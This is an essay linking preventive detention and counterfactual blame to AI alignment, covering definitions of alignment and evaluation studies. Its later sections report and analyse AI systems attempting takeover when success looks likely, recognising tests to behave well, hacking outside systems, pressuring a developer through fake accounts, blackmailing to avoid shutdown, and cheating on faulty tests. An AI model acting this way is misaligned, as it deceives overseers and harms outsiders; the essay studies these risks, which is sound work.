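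Of a sample of 98 Baxstrom patients who eventually left hospital altogether, 14 became violent. Eleven of the 14 were among the 36 patients who were under 50 and had a more serious criminal record. Keeping those 36 in hospital would have prevented most of the violence, but it would also have detained 25 people who harmed nobody.

The table assumes that there is a fact about what each person would have done, but there may be none if free choices are undetermined. We could then say only that each of the 320 people detained in the first row had about an 11 per cent chance of being violent, and that we would expect 35 of them to be. The objection to detaining them would be that the court had locked up 320 people who were each very likely to do no harm, rather than that 285 of them would not have been violent.

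No calculation can settle how many unnecessary detentions are acceptable. Lawyers often say that it is better to let ten guilty people go free than to punish one innocent person, yet preventive detention frequently confines more people who would have been harmless than people who would have done harm. Steadman notes that the public tolerates this in mental hospitals partly because it never sees the people who would have been harmless. But someone who accepts quarantine for contagious diseases already accepts confining some people who would never have infected anyone.

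### When the state may detain responsible people

Ferdinand Schoeman developed this comparison in 1979, arguing that if we may isolate the carrier of a deadly disease, who has done nothing wrong, we may also isolate a person who is very likely to be violent, as long as the conditions are no worse than safety requires. Pereboom and a fellow sceptic, the philosopher Gregg Caruso, have based a complete alternative to punishment on this comparison. They would detain only people who pose a serious threat, use the mildest effective measure, and try to make detainees safe to release.

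These conditions would rule out much of what England did to its IPP prisoners. But the comparison with disease has a weakness, because a carrier infects people without deciding to, while a violent man has to decide to attack. Locking him up for a choice he has not yet made seems to treat him as though he could not choose otherwise. Pereboom and Caruso can rightly answer that the danger to a victim is the same in either case, but their view then gives no reason in principle against detaining somebody like Konrad, the stationer who would have enjoyed having a prisoner in his power, if the evidence about him were good enough. They rely instead on the difficulty of getting such evidence and on the weight they give to liberty.

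Morse thinks the state may legitimately lock people up only because they deserve it for a crime or because a disorder leaves them unable to respond to reasons. Neither reason covers a responsible man who is dangerous but has committed no crime. Morse mostly accepts that we must leave such people free, but in a 1996 essay he explored treating them as reckless in extreme cases, on the grounds that a man who knows he is very likely to hurt somebody and does nothing about it is already taking an unjustified risk with other people's lives. Under this proposal, a violent man who took precautions, as Jimmy did when he kept away from the restaurant because he knew he would give in, would have committed no offence. The proposal would apply to very few people, because hardly anyone believes he is almost certain to commit a serious crime.

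Ferzan starts from self-defence. You may push an attacker away before he strikes, and he cannot complain, because he has made himself liable to it. Ferzan argues that the state may likewise restrain a person who has formed a plan to do serious harm and taken some step towards it, even if he has not yet committed an attempt. The restraint must be proportionate, and might be surveillance or a ban on going somewhere instead of prison. What he would do still matters, but his own present plan makes him liable. This theory would not have justified holding IPP prisoners based on a risk assessment, since many of them had no plan.

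Walen argues instead that the state owes every responsible adult a presumption that he will obey the law, so it may not detain him on the basis of statistics or his personality. A person who commits a serious crime can lose the benefit of that presumption for a time, and the state may then detain him beyond what he deserves as punishment. This fits the way American and German law make past offences a condition of detention. Walen's theory would allow the state to keep detaining some people like Hendricks, whereas Ferzan's would require evidence of a new plan.

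Walen's theory needs a limit on how long a person loses the presumption. If any serious offence were enough to lose it for good, the state could hold a man for life after a minimum term of two years, as happened in England. A natural limit would depend on the gravity of the crime, but then the length of detention would no longer match the danger that justified it. On Walen's theory, the state would therefore sometimes have to release people who are still dangerous, which seems right if they are responsible for their own choices.

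### Punishing before the crime

Most defenders of preventive detention insist that it is not punishment. Some philosophers have asked whether the state could openly punish someone for a crime he has not yet committed.

Christopher New argued in "Time and Punishment" (1992) that punishing someone before they commit a crime can sometimes be justified. He imagined a driver who intends to speed in a remote place where the police will not be able to catch him afterwards. The police know he will do it, so they fine him beforehand, and he then speeds. New thinks the driver has paid what he owes. In his view, the only good reason to wait until after a crime to punish it is that we normally aren't sure enough that it will happen.

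Saul Smilansky replied in "The Time to Punish" (1994) that the driver is still innocent when he pays. Until he speeds he can change his mind, and respecting him as a person means leaving him the chance to do so. Even if the police are right that he won't, Smilansky thinks punishing him now treats his decision as though it were already made. New answered that believing the driver will speed does not insult him if we know he will.

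Smilansky later turned the example against compatibilists. If a perfectly informed scientist could work out that the driver will speed, and the driver will be fully to blame for it, a compatibilist seems to have no deep reason not to punish him today. A compatibilist could reply that blame is a response to what a person has done, so the driver can't deserve it yet, even if he is certain to speed. Someone who holds the actual-conduct view can give the same reply.

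New's argument offers little support for detention. His driver does commit the offence he was punished for, but a prisoner whose detention succeeds never commits the predicted crime. If the state punished the prisoner for that crime, it would be punishing him for something he only *would* have done. Zimmerman's view, that people can be as blameworthy for what they would have done as for what they do, seems to allow that he deserves this. New's argument does not, since it relies on a crime that really will occur.

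### Predicting crimes from profiles

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has forbidden companies and authorities to sell or use an AI system that assesses how likely a person is to commit a crime *solely* by profiling them or assessing their personality. The reason given in the preamble is that people "should always be judged on their actual behaviour". This reason is very close to the actual-conduct view, and it goes beyond a worry about accuracy, because it would apply even to a profile that was usually right.

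The ban is narrow, however. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of whether somebody was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts linked to the crime. They may also use systems that combine a profile with other information, although the Act classes many of these as high-risk and sets stricter requirements for them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems but not changing the ban. The ban covers only AI, so a psychiatrist who judged a man dangerous from his personality, without examining him, would not break it.

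Britain's Ministry of Justice has studied whether officials could predict who will kill. The civil liberties group Statewatch revealed the work, originally called the Homicide Prediction Project, in April 2025 from documents it had obtained under freedom of information law. The project used police and government records about between 100,000 and 500,000 people. Statewatch said the records covered people who had never been convicted of anything and included sensitive information, such as histories of self-harm. The ministry said that it used data only on people with at least one conviction, and that the project was for research only.

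Homicide is so rare that even a very good tool would mostly pick out people who would never kill anyone. Suppose that 100 people out of 500,000 would go on to kill someone. A tool that found half of them, and wrongly marked only 1 per cent of everyone else, would mark 50 future killers and about 5,000 other people.

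## Defining AI alignment by what a system would do

People who build AI systems also have to judge what a system would do in circumstances it has not yet faced. Researchers call a system aligned, roughly, if it acts as its designers or users intend. A system with a spotless record may be aligned, or it may resemble Thomson's untempted judge and never have had a good opportunity to act otherwise.

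The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls an AI system misaligned if it has "a propensity to exhibit behaviours that conflict with the intentions" of developers, users or society. A propensity is a disposition, so on this definition a system could be misaligned before it had done anything wrong. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), scientists still largely do not understand what goals or values, if any, today's most advanced systems have. Researchers mostly study whether a system behaves as intended, and rarely study its dispositions directly.

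### How a good record can mislead

Suppose an AI system, System A, values a harmful success, such as taking over its operator's computers, at 10. It values a failed attempt at −20, because the operator would shut it down, and it values helping at 5. If an attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding, it is worth 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 20 on average. This is more than the value of helping only if *p* is greater than 25/30, or about 83 per cent.

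| Chance of success | Average value of an attempt | Value of helping | What System A does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −20 | 5 | helps |
| 50% | −5 | 5 | helps |
| 80% | 4 | 5 | helps |
| 85% | 5.5 | 5 | attempts harm |
| 100% | 10 | 5 | attempts harm |

The system's values are the same in every row. Its chance of success might rise because it gets a new option, for instance if somebody leaves a password in a file, or because it becomes better at hacking. In either case, years of helpful conduct could end without any change in what the system values.

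System B has the same values except that it rates helping at 12. Even a guaranteed success is worth only 10 to it, so it always helps. The two systems have identical records as long as neither sees a chance of success above 83 per cent, just as Emil, the guard whose colleague never left the room, had the same record as a kind guard.

Many arguments about the dangers of AI start from the fact that power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this does not show that AI systems would seize power. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if certain of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Thorstad is like System B in this respect. In an intermediate case, a system that valued helping at 9 would attempt harm only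 if its chance of success were above 97 per cent.

### The Omnipotence Test

In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, asks designers to suppose that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. They should still expect it to remain aligned, or at least to fail safely, for example by pausing to ask its user. If they expect it to do something destructive, they should treat that as a bug. System A fails this test because its chance of success would be 100 per cent if it had unlimited power.

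Yudkowsky (2016 or earlier) compares this to NASA discovering that an alignment of four planets would crash a rocket's software and make its engines explode. Even if no such alignment were due for a hundred years, NASA would say the program had a major bug, since a failure in one odd case shows that it handles some general case wrongly. Similarly, imagining System A with unlimited power reveals a preference it has even without that power.

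The test affects how people design safeguards. A pause button works only if the AI cannot gain power faster than someone can press it. Yudkowsky would prefer an AI that detects its own new abilities and pauses until a programmer has approved them. Outside barriers, such as a metal cage that blocks radio signals, are a backup in case the design fails. Yudkowsky also thinks an AI that searches for a way round a security measure is already faulty, even if the search finds nothing.

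Readers debated the proposal in the comments on Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, another copy of the page. A commenter the others call Paul asked whether an AI made of many parts has to be safe even if one part becomes omniscient and the others do not. He thought this would be a nice property but an ambitious one, and he did not expect such large gaps to open unnoticed. He granted that one can always ask why the real gap should be small enough, but he did not find the question compelling when we can say fairly precisely how small it needs to be. Someone replied that a good design would notice one part getting too far ahead and suspend the system, and asked what would keep the AI safe if the gap did open. In another comment, someone pointed out that Paul had called the gap unlikely but had not said it would be harmless.

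Paul's attitude is normal in engineering. Planets do line up eventually, but nothing will ever be omnipotent, and nobody calls a bridge defective because an infinite weight would break it. Unlike a bridge, however, System A chooses when to attempt harm, and it chooses the moments when its operators have most underestimated it, so a safety margin gives less protection than it would for a bridge.

### Full and practical alignment

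The philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed a different pair of standards in 2021. Both concern misaligned behaviour, which he defines as unintended behaviour caused by problems with a system's objectives. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price has made a mistake, like an employee who gives a bad presentation, whereas a misaligned system is more like an employee who steals.

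A system is fully aligned if it would not behave in a misaligned way on any input compatible with the basic physical conditions of our universe. These inputs include absurdly unlikely events, such as a nuclear bomb, an asteroid and a lightning bolt all hitting the same bridge in Indiana in the same millisecond, but not a change in the laws of physics. A fully aligned system need not share all its designers' values, and it may shut down or ask for guidance when it meets something they did not plan for.

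By "inputs" Carlsmith meant information that reaches the system through the channels its designers intended, such as text prompts. He left out direct changes to its internals, such as its weights, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. Such changes might turn it into a different system, and he is asking how this one responds to the world. A soldier's loyalty, he says, need not withstand arbitrary kinds of brain surgery. Lewis dealt with finks similarly, by asking what a thing would do if it kept the property it has now. Carlsmith admits that the line may be hard to draw. For instance, if a system keeps learning from its conversations, an ordinary message can change its weights too.

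Carlsmith's standard also differs from the Omnipotence Test because it concerns a system with the abilities it actually has. He doubts that there is a single "omnipotent Joe", let alone an omnipotent Coca-Cola company or an omnipotent version of his mother's dog. We would have to say how the dog became omnipotent, and what it wanted afterward might depend on how that happened. He would rather ask how a particular process, such as a certain kind of retraining, would change a particular system.

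This problem differs from the one about Saul at Keilah. There is usually a fact about what an ordinary program would do, because the program, its input and any random numbers it uses settle the output. But if we ask what an omnipotent version of the program would do, it is unclear which program we mean, just as it was unclear what the timid Georg would have done if he had been bold.

A hypothetical System C has System A's values, but its abilities are so limited that no input could lead it to expect more than a 60 per cent chance of success. It would never attempt harm, so it is fully aligned by Carlsmith's definition, but it fails the Omnipotence Test. Carlsmith would not call it fully aligned if some input could lead it to improve its own abilities in unintended ways, or could make it more capable and so lead it to misbehave. Otherwise he treats preventing such changes as a separate problem.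 On Yudkowsky's view, System C already has a bug, and an upgrade would only expose it.

A system is *practically* aligned if it does not engage in misaligned behaviour on any input it will actually receive. System A can be practically aligned through circumstantial luck, if it never meets an opening better than 83 per cent. Carlsmith considers it a red flag if a system would seize power in some physically possible situation, since its designers then have to predict or control the situations it meets. But he says practical alignment is what we ultimately care about. A system's responses to inputs it never receives do not harm anyone.

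The difference between the two standards matters less as people use a system more. Suppose that one task in 100,000 gives System A an opening better than 83 per cent. In a trial of 1,000 tasks, it has about a 1 per cent chance of meeting at least one such opening. In 10 million tasks, it would meet about 100. Konrad, the stationer who would have enjoyed having a prisoner in his power, could live his whole life without getting one, but a popular AI system handles millions of tasks, so it will probably meet even rare openings.

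### What Carlsmith asks of a safe system now

Carlsmith has since developed these ideas in a series of essays. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, he sets the goal of getting the main benefits of superintelligent AI, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at almost every mental task, without losing control of it. This goal does not require the AI to share our values completely, or require us to know how to keep ever more powerful systems safe. He also rejects the assumption that an aligned system must be trustworthy with any amount of power, since developers may achieve safety partly by controlling what options a system has.

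In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith applies the idea behind practical alignment to what he calls dangerous inputs, situations in which an AI could actually escape human control. An AI has to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it will in fact meet, not on every conceivable one. "Inputs" here means the AI's whole situation, including its history and its options. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had one. He thinks it is much harder to be confident about an AI, partly because it may be trying to mislead the people who study it.

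Carlsmith also distinguishes new options from new abilities. Giving an extremely nice person the chance to kill you and steal your money is more worrying if they have first taken an untested intelligence-enhancing drug, because the drug may change their psychology in ways that are hard to predict. He therefore recommends improving an AI's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, and testing it again before it gets any.

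Some writers on AI safety imagine a "seed" AI that has to stay safe while it improves itself until it has vastly superhuman power. Carlsmith replies that the behavior that matters comes at the beginning. If the seed AI refuses to start improving itself without permission, the powerful AI never exists, and it does not matter what that AI would have done. This answers the Omnipotence Test well if the AI would have to take its power for itself. It does not help if developers hand over the power, as Carlsmith expects them to do in stages. Each generation of AI then has to be safe enough to help with the next.

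### Alignment as a stable disposition

Both of Carlsmith's definitions concern behaviour, while Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, proposes looking at what produces it. In Zare's account, a system is dispositionally aligned if the internal processes that respond to values stay appropriate when contexts, incentives and evaluators change, and if its reasons for acting survive superficial changes in the situation. Zare contrasts this with conforming outputs. An AI might refuse a harmful request because it has a stable understanding of why the request is harmful, because something in the wording resembles a test, or because refusing has earned rewards before.

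The idea comes from Aristotle, who distinguished virtuous people from merely self-controlled ones. Both do the right thing, but self-controlled people do it against their inclinations. Viktor, the manager whose conscience always stops him from humiliating his staff, is self-controlled in this sense.

Zare suggests testing whether a disposition is stable by temporarily disturbing a system's internal states. Recovery alone would prove little, since any system drifts back once a disturbance ends. Researchers would have to compare the system with another that behaves the same way in tests but acquired its behaviour differently, for example from a prompt instead of training. If both recover identically, the test does not distinguish them.

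Zare stresses that a vicious disposition can be at least as stable as a virtuous one. If somebody temporarily lowered the value that System A places on a harmful success from 10 to 2, and the value later returned to 10, System A would have shown a stable vice. We therefore need a separate moral judgment about which dispositions are good, and Zare does not claim to provide one. Zare also thinks that character in the full sense requires a continuous history, an integrated sense of self and something at stake for the system, and that current language models lack these.

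Adding a System D shows how the definitions differ. It has System A's values and an automatic mechanism that suspends it whenever it expects a better than 60 per cent chance of succeeding at harm. Suppose none of the four systems ever actually encounters a chance that high.

| System | Passes the Omnipotence Test | Fully aligned | Practically aligned | Has a good, stable disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
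| A: values helping at 5 | no | no | yes | no |
| B: values helping at 12 | yes | yes | yes | yes, if its values are stable |
| C: A's values, very limited abilities | no | yes | yes | no |
| D: A's values, automatic suspension | yes | yes | yes | no |

System D passes the Omnipotence Test because the test allows a system to fail safely, although System D's mechanism only masks what it would otherwise do. Yudkowsky would still object to System D on principle, since he thinks nobody should build an AI that tries to hurt us and then try to stop it. The entries for System B also assume that, even with unlimited power, it would have no other harmful option that it valued above 12. This is hard to check, which is one reason to share Carlsmith's doubts about omnipotent versions of things.

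### Is alignment well defined?

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find that alignment researchers disagree about what they are trying to align. Some call a system aligned if it reliably does the tasks people give it. Others call it aligned if its use in society does not create or worsen harmful trends. A third group calls it aligned if it does not work towards undesirable effects in the world, such as a takeover. A system can therefore be aligned in the first sense and misaligned in the third. The aims can also conflict. For example, making a system state fewer falsehoods improves its service, but researchers who fear a takeover may object that it also makes a dangerous system more competent.

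Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that alignment is not well defined. People's intentions conflict and change, and after a disaster almost any result can be described as unintended. Suppose an AI in 2000 had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If transformers later did great harm, a definition based on consequences would make that AI misaligned in retrospect, even though it did what everyone wanted at the time. Großmann concludes that we should set the target in advance. We cannot tell whether a system was misaligned just from whether it did harm.

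Carlsmith accepts part of this. Designers may have had no intention about how a household robot should react to an asteroid impact, so he suggests that "unwanted" may sometimes be a better word than "unintended". A definition of this kind depends on two counterfactuals: what the system would do, and what its designers would have wanted if they had thought about it. The second is often easy to judge. If a company's rules for its AI implied that it should kill everyone in some unforeseen situation, we can safely say that the company did not intend this.

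Großmann also cites a proof that no general procedure can decide, for every sufficiently powerful program, whether it would meet a given alignment standard on all possible inputs. This is a serious obstacle to certifying full alignment, although particular, restricted systems might still be verifiable. The definition remains clear, just as "This glass would survive every possible blow" has a clear meaning even if nobody can test every blow.

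### Risk without blame

If harm comes only from conduct, perhaps safety does not require judging a system's dispositions. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) argue in *Norms at a Price* that safety should not rest on such a judgment. They imagine an email agent that must never disclose private messages. It discloses none while somebody reviews its traffic, but once the review stops, it forwards a few to rescue a stalled negotiation. Training responds only to conduct that somebody scores, so it cannot distinguish this agent from one that would never disclose any. We would most need a good disposition when nobody is watching, but that is also when we have no evidence of it.

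Baum and colleagues add that a good disposition would be the wrong goal even if we could verify it. When we trust people's characters, we also let them weigh reasons, make exceptions and answer for their decisions. People have a claim to this treatment, but AI systems by default do not. For clear prohibitions, it would be better to make the forbidden act impossible. The law sometimes does this with people who manage others' property, by removing a conflict of interest instead of examining their motives. In the numerical example, removing the harmful option reduces its chance of success to zero, so it no longer matters whether a system is A or B.

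This works only for options that somebody has thought of and can close off. Baum and colleagues concede that no list of forbidden acts could cover some wrongs, such as certain kinds of manipulation, and that avoiding those may require something like a good disposition. Carlsmith also points out that the more useful work we want from an AI, the less we can restrict its options.

Developers who cannot remove every harmful option have to predict what a system will do with those that remain, and its average conduct is not enough to predict this. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a 2026 paper, argues that alignment researchers must give evidence that hazardous behaviour is absent even when people try to provoke it, and must put limits on the worst outcomes. If System A gets a good opportunity to do harm in only one task out of 100,000, its average conduct is excellent whatever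 it does in that task. Predicting what it will do there requires knowing something about its values. On the character view, conduct matters as evidence of a disposition, whereas for safety the disposition matters as evidence of future conduct.

Nobody has to decide whether System A deserves blame for what it would do. Hartman argues that Jan has no reason to resent Charles just because he would have gambled away their savings, but if she knows that he would, she has an excellent reason to move the money. Similarly, Zare says that a system does not deserve praise or blame just for having a stable disposition.

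Precautions against an AI are also easier to justify than preventive detention, as long as the AI has no interests of its own. Developers who needlessly hold back a harmless system deprive people of its benefits but do not wrong the system. Carlsmith thinks AI systems may well matter morally, and that nearly all the methods of control he discusses would then raise serious ethical questions. To confine a system because of what it would do, developers would then need the kind of justification that courts need to detain a person.

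## Testing what AI systems would do

Jan can move the family's savings only if she somehow learns that Charles would gamble them away. Developers who want to take precautions against an AI system also need evidence of what it would do, and they must get that evidence by ordinary means.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set out its evidence in August 2026 in its *Risk Report* (2026). The report covers the models the company had by 15 July. The most capable were Mythos 5 and an unreleased system, Model 2. One part considers whether a model working inside an organisation might use its access to tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research, and so make a catastrophe more likely. Anthropic calls this risk low. In February it had called it very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with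 its bioweapon filters off*.

### Pervasive and context-dependent misalignment

Anthropic distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which would show across a wide range of inputs, from context-dependent misalignment, which would show only on particular ones. The difference is much like that between a fragile glass, which would break almost anywhere it was hit, and a concrete block with one weak corner.

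Anthropic thinks its models are very unlikely to have a severe pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice. It offers four kinds of evidence:

- Earlier Claude models, trained in similar ways, showed nothing of the kind.
- When Anthropic deliberately trained models to be misaligned, their bad behaviour was not subtle.
- Its ordinary training is unlikely to have produced such a fault without any sign of it appearing along the way.
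- Its alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations of each model, gives a fault many opportunities to show.

The same evidence does less to rule out context-dependent misalignment, because a fault that rarely shows is easy to miss. Anthropic therefore claims only that the expected harm from it is low. A model would have to do a great many things right to cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic thinks current models are not capable enough. By contrast, Anthropic is confident that pervasive misalignment is absent, but thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it were present.

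The two cases need different arguments because random tests are much more likely to catch frequent misbehaviour than rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in a proportion *p* of situations and testers try *n* of them at random, the chance that they find no misbehaviour is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the model misbehaves in 10 per cent of situations, 100 tests would find nothing only about once in 38,000 attempts. If it misbehaves in one situation in 100,000, 100 tests would find nothing 99.9 per cent of the time, and 10,000 tests would find nothing 90 per cent of the time. Testers can do better by choosing situations where they expect misbehaviour, but only if they guess correctly.

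The calculation also assumes that a model acts in a test as it would anywhere else. Anthropic's case depends on a similar assumption, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on to evaluate them. If they did, a clean record would be much weaker evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, that a model's abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

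METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that the risk was low, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing.

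The two organisations agree on the rating, but their reasons support different predictions. A model that is safe because it has no wish to do harm may stay safe after an upgrade, but if it is safe because it could not succeed, as with System C, the upgrade removes that reason. Practical alignment, which concerns only the inputs a system will receive, can depend on either reason, but lasts only as long as that reason holds.

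### When the model knows it is a test

AI developers, like psychologists who study how people behave unobserved, have to keep their subjects from noticing the observer. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is badly misaligned, and that an assessment would expose such a model 90 per cent of the time. A clean result then lowers the chance to about 1 per cent. But if four out of five misaligned models would recognise that they were being assessed and behave well, the assessment would expose only 18 per cent of misaligned models, and a clean result would lower the chance only to about 8 per cent.

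Anthropic thinks its assessment holds up despite this problem. METR (2026) reviewed the company's earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly on this point, warning in March that the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened the results.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left the internet connected, and the safeguards that restrict hacking by Anthropic's released models were switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes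 one case in which it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is because they were better trained or because they were more aware of being evaluated. Both explanations predict good conduct in the exercise, so the results can't show which is right. Anthropic had not examined the records of these runs when it published its August rating.

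Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents, in which Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access. A set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet, and they broke into systems belonging to outsiders. This reverses Milgram's experiment, in which participants were told that fake shocks were real. If the models believed they were in a simulation, the incidents are evidence of how they treat targets they think are fictional, but much weaker evidence of how they treat targets they think are real.

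Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records, mostly of tests and training, for signs of internet access. It had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the first scan, and found no other incident as serious. A search of that size is good evidence of what the models had done in those settings, but it leaves open what they would do in others.

Researchers can also invent a predicament and watch what a model does. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes scenarios from the year before in which models would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down, and adds cases in which models sabotaged code or assisted fraud. A scenario like this can prove that a model does such a thing in some circumstances, but it cannot show how common those circumstances are. The more contrived the predicament, the easier it also is for the model to recognise as a test.

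### Changing what the model believes

Anton, the shopkeeper who cares only about profit, is honest as long as honesty is profitable. AI training can produce something similar. In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that does whatever the grader rewards is a mimic of one that does what its developers want, because the two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

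In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to ask about a model what we asked about Anton. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and the developer's leadership prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same tasks. If each copy does what it learned the grader prefers, the grader's preferences are influencing its behavior.

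The researchers didn't state the grader's preference in the prompt because a model might not believe it or might treat it as a trap. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 took a prompt contrasting the grader's preference with the users' as a test, and wrote the code that users would want. The documents also had to describe a conflict between what the grader wanted and what someone else wanted. When they described only one authority's wishes, a model trained to please the company's leadership followed those wishes anyway, because it inferred that the leadership would agree with them.

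To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. The method usually identified whom each model was trained to please, except that the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model, which had learned its role least well. They may be right, but a critic could count the result against the method.

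They then studied snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. In one task the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish the job.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
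| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Learning that the grader rewards finishing the task rather than honesty roughly doubled the odds that the early snapshot would break its promise, and multiplied the late snapshot's odds by about 68. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern. The late snapshot kept its promise 91 per cent of the time when the grader seemed to reward honesty, so an ordinary test in those conditions would have made it look fairly trustworthy.

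This is better evidence about a disposition than any record of good behaviour, because it varies the one circumstance in which two explanations of that behaviour make different predictions. It does not show whether the model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, or whether the released o3 would act the same way. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested and think a model may seek reward in one setting but not in another, which is similar to Doris's idea of narrow traits.

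Training on the documents also alters the weights of the model being tested. Both sets of documents made the early snapshot break its promise much less often, probably because so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent. Carlsmith's definition of alignment leaves out changes to a system's weights, but the changes here are meant only to teach the model a false fact, as a conversation might teach one to a person. Comparing the two copies removes whatever effects they share, but both copies are altered, so we still have to infer what the original would do.

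### Changing the company an agent keeps

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, kept the model the same and changed its surroundings. Each AI agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct solution could pass them all. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

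When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams whose members could read one another's earlier work, 94 per cent of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Most of these experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, whose weights did not change.

Two things could explain the difference. Seeing the cheat accepted may have worked as permission, or the cheat may simply have shown agents how to do it. If agents lacked only the method, a lone agent's honesty would tell us little about its willingness to cheat. Vaid tested this by changing one feature at a time:

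- Lone agents who saw a working cheat with no sign of where it came from cheated in 12 of 60 cases, compared with 4 of 60 without it.
- Lone agents who saw no cheat, but read one sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, cheated in 30 of 68 cases.
- A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96 to 68 per cent.

Permission clearly matters, then. But most agents copied even a cheat marked as rejected, which suggests that having a method matters as well.

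Milgram's participants were far less likely to obey when two other teachers refused to go on, and the agents were also less likely to cheat when a teammate objected. When agents could see one example of cheating, with no indication of whether it had been accepted, 61 of 80 copied it. That number fell to 12 after one honest teammate posted a warning, and to 2 after two warnings. But when the cheat had been marked as accepted, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning.

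Milgram's figures describe a group, not any one man in it. Vaid's agents were separate runs of the same model, so their rates describe how one system tends to respond to a set of problems. Researchers can recreate an AI system's circumstances as often as they like, which they cannot do for the emigrant. But they cannot try every circumstance, and anyone who had tested Vaid's model only on its own would have missed most of its tendency to cheat.

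Seeing an accepted cheat also does not seem to have corrupted the model in any lasting way. Agents that had seen one cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. It is more natural to say that the model was always disposed to cheat in such surroundings and that the experiment triggered this disposition.

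Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. If we treat these cases as independent trials, the result is still compatible with a cheating rate of up to about 3.5 per cent. Another study that Vaid discusses found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the set-up. The experiments also covered only programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of them the researcher planted the first cheat.

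### How much belongs to the model

Instructions can affect a model's answers more than the choice of model does. EigenBench (2025) compares the values of language models by having them answer the same scenarios and judge one another's answers against a written statement of values. When its developers assigned personas to several models, the persona explained 79 per cent of the variance in scores and the underlying model explained 21 per cent.

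The shares depend on which personas and models the researchers chose, just as Milgram's average depended on which versions of his experiment he ran, so they don't show that four fifths of a model's character comes from its prompt. If the personas had differed from one another twice as much and nothing else had changed, their variance would have been four times as great and their share about 94 per cent. The result does show that a score describes a model together with its instructions, and that some of the model's tendencies persist when the instructions change. A developer who tests a model under one persona therefore learns rather little about how it will act when a customer gives it another.

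### What models say about themselves

Asking a model what it would do is much easier than testing it, but models' accounts of themselves are unreliable. People are also bad at answering such questions. Some students, for example, wrongly predicted that they would defy an unethical experimenter.

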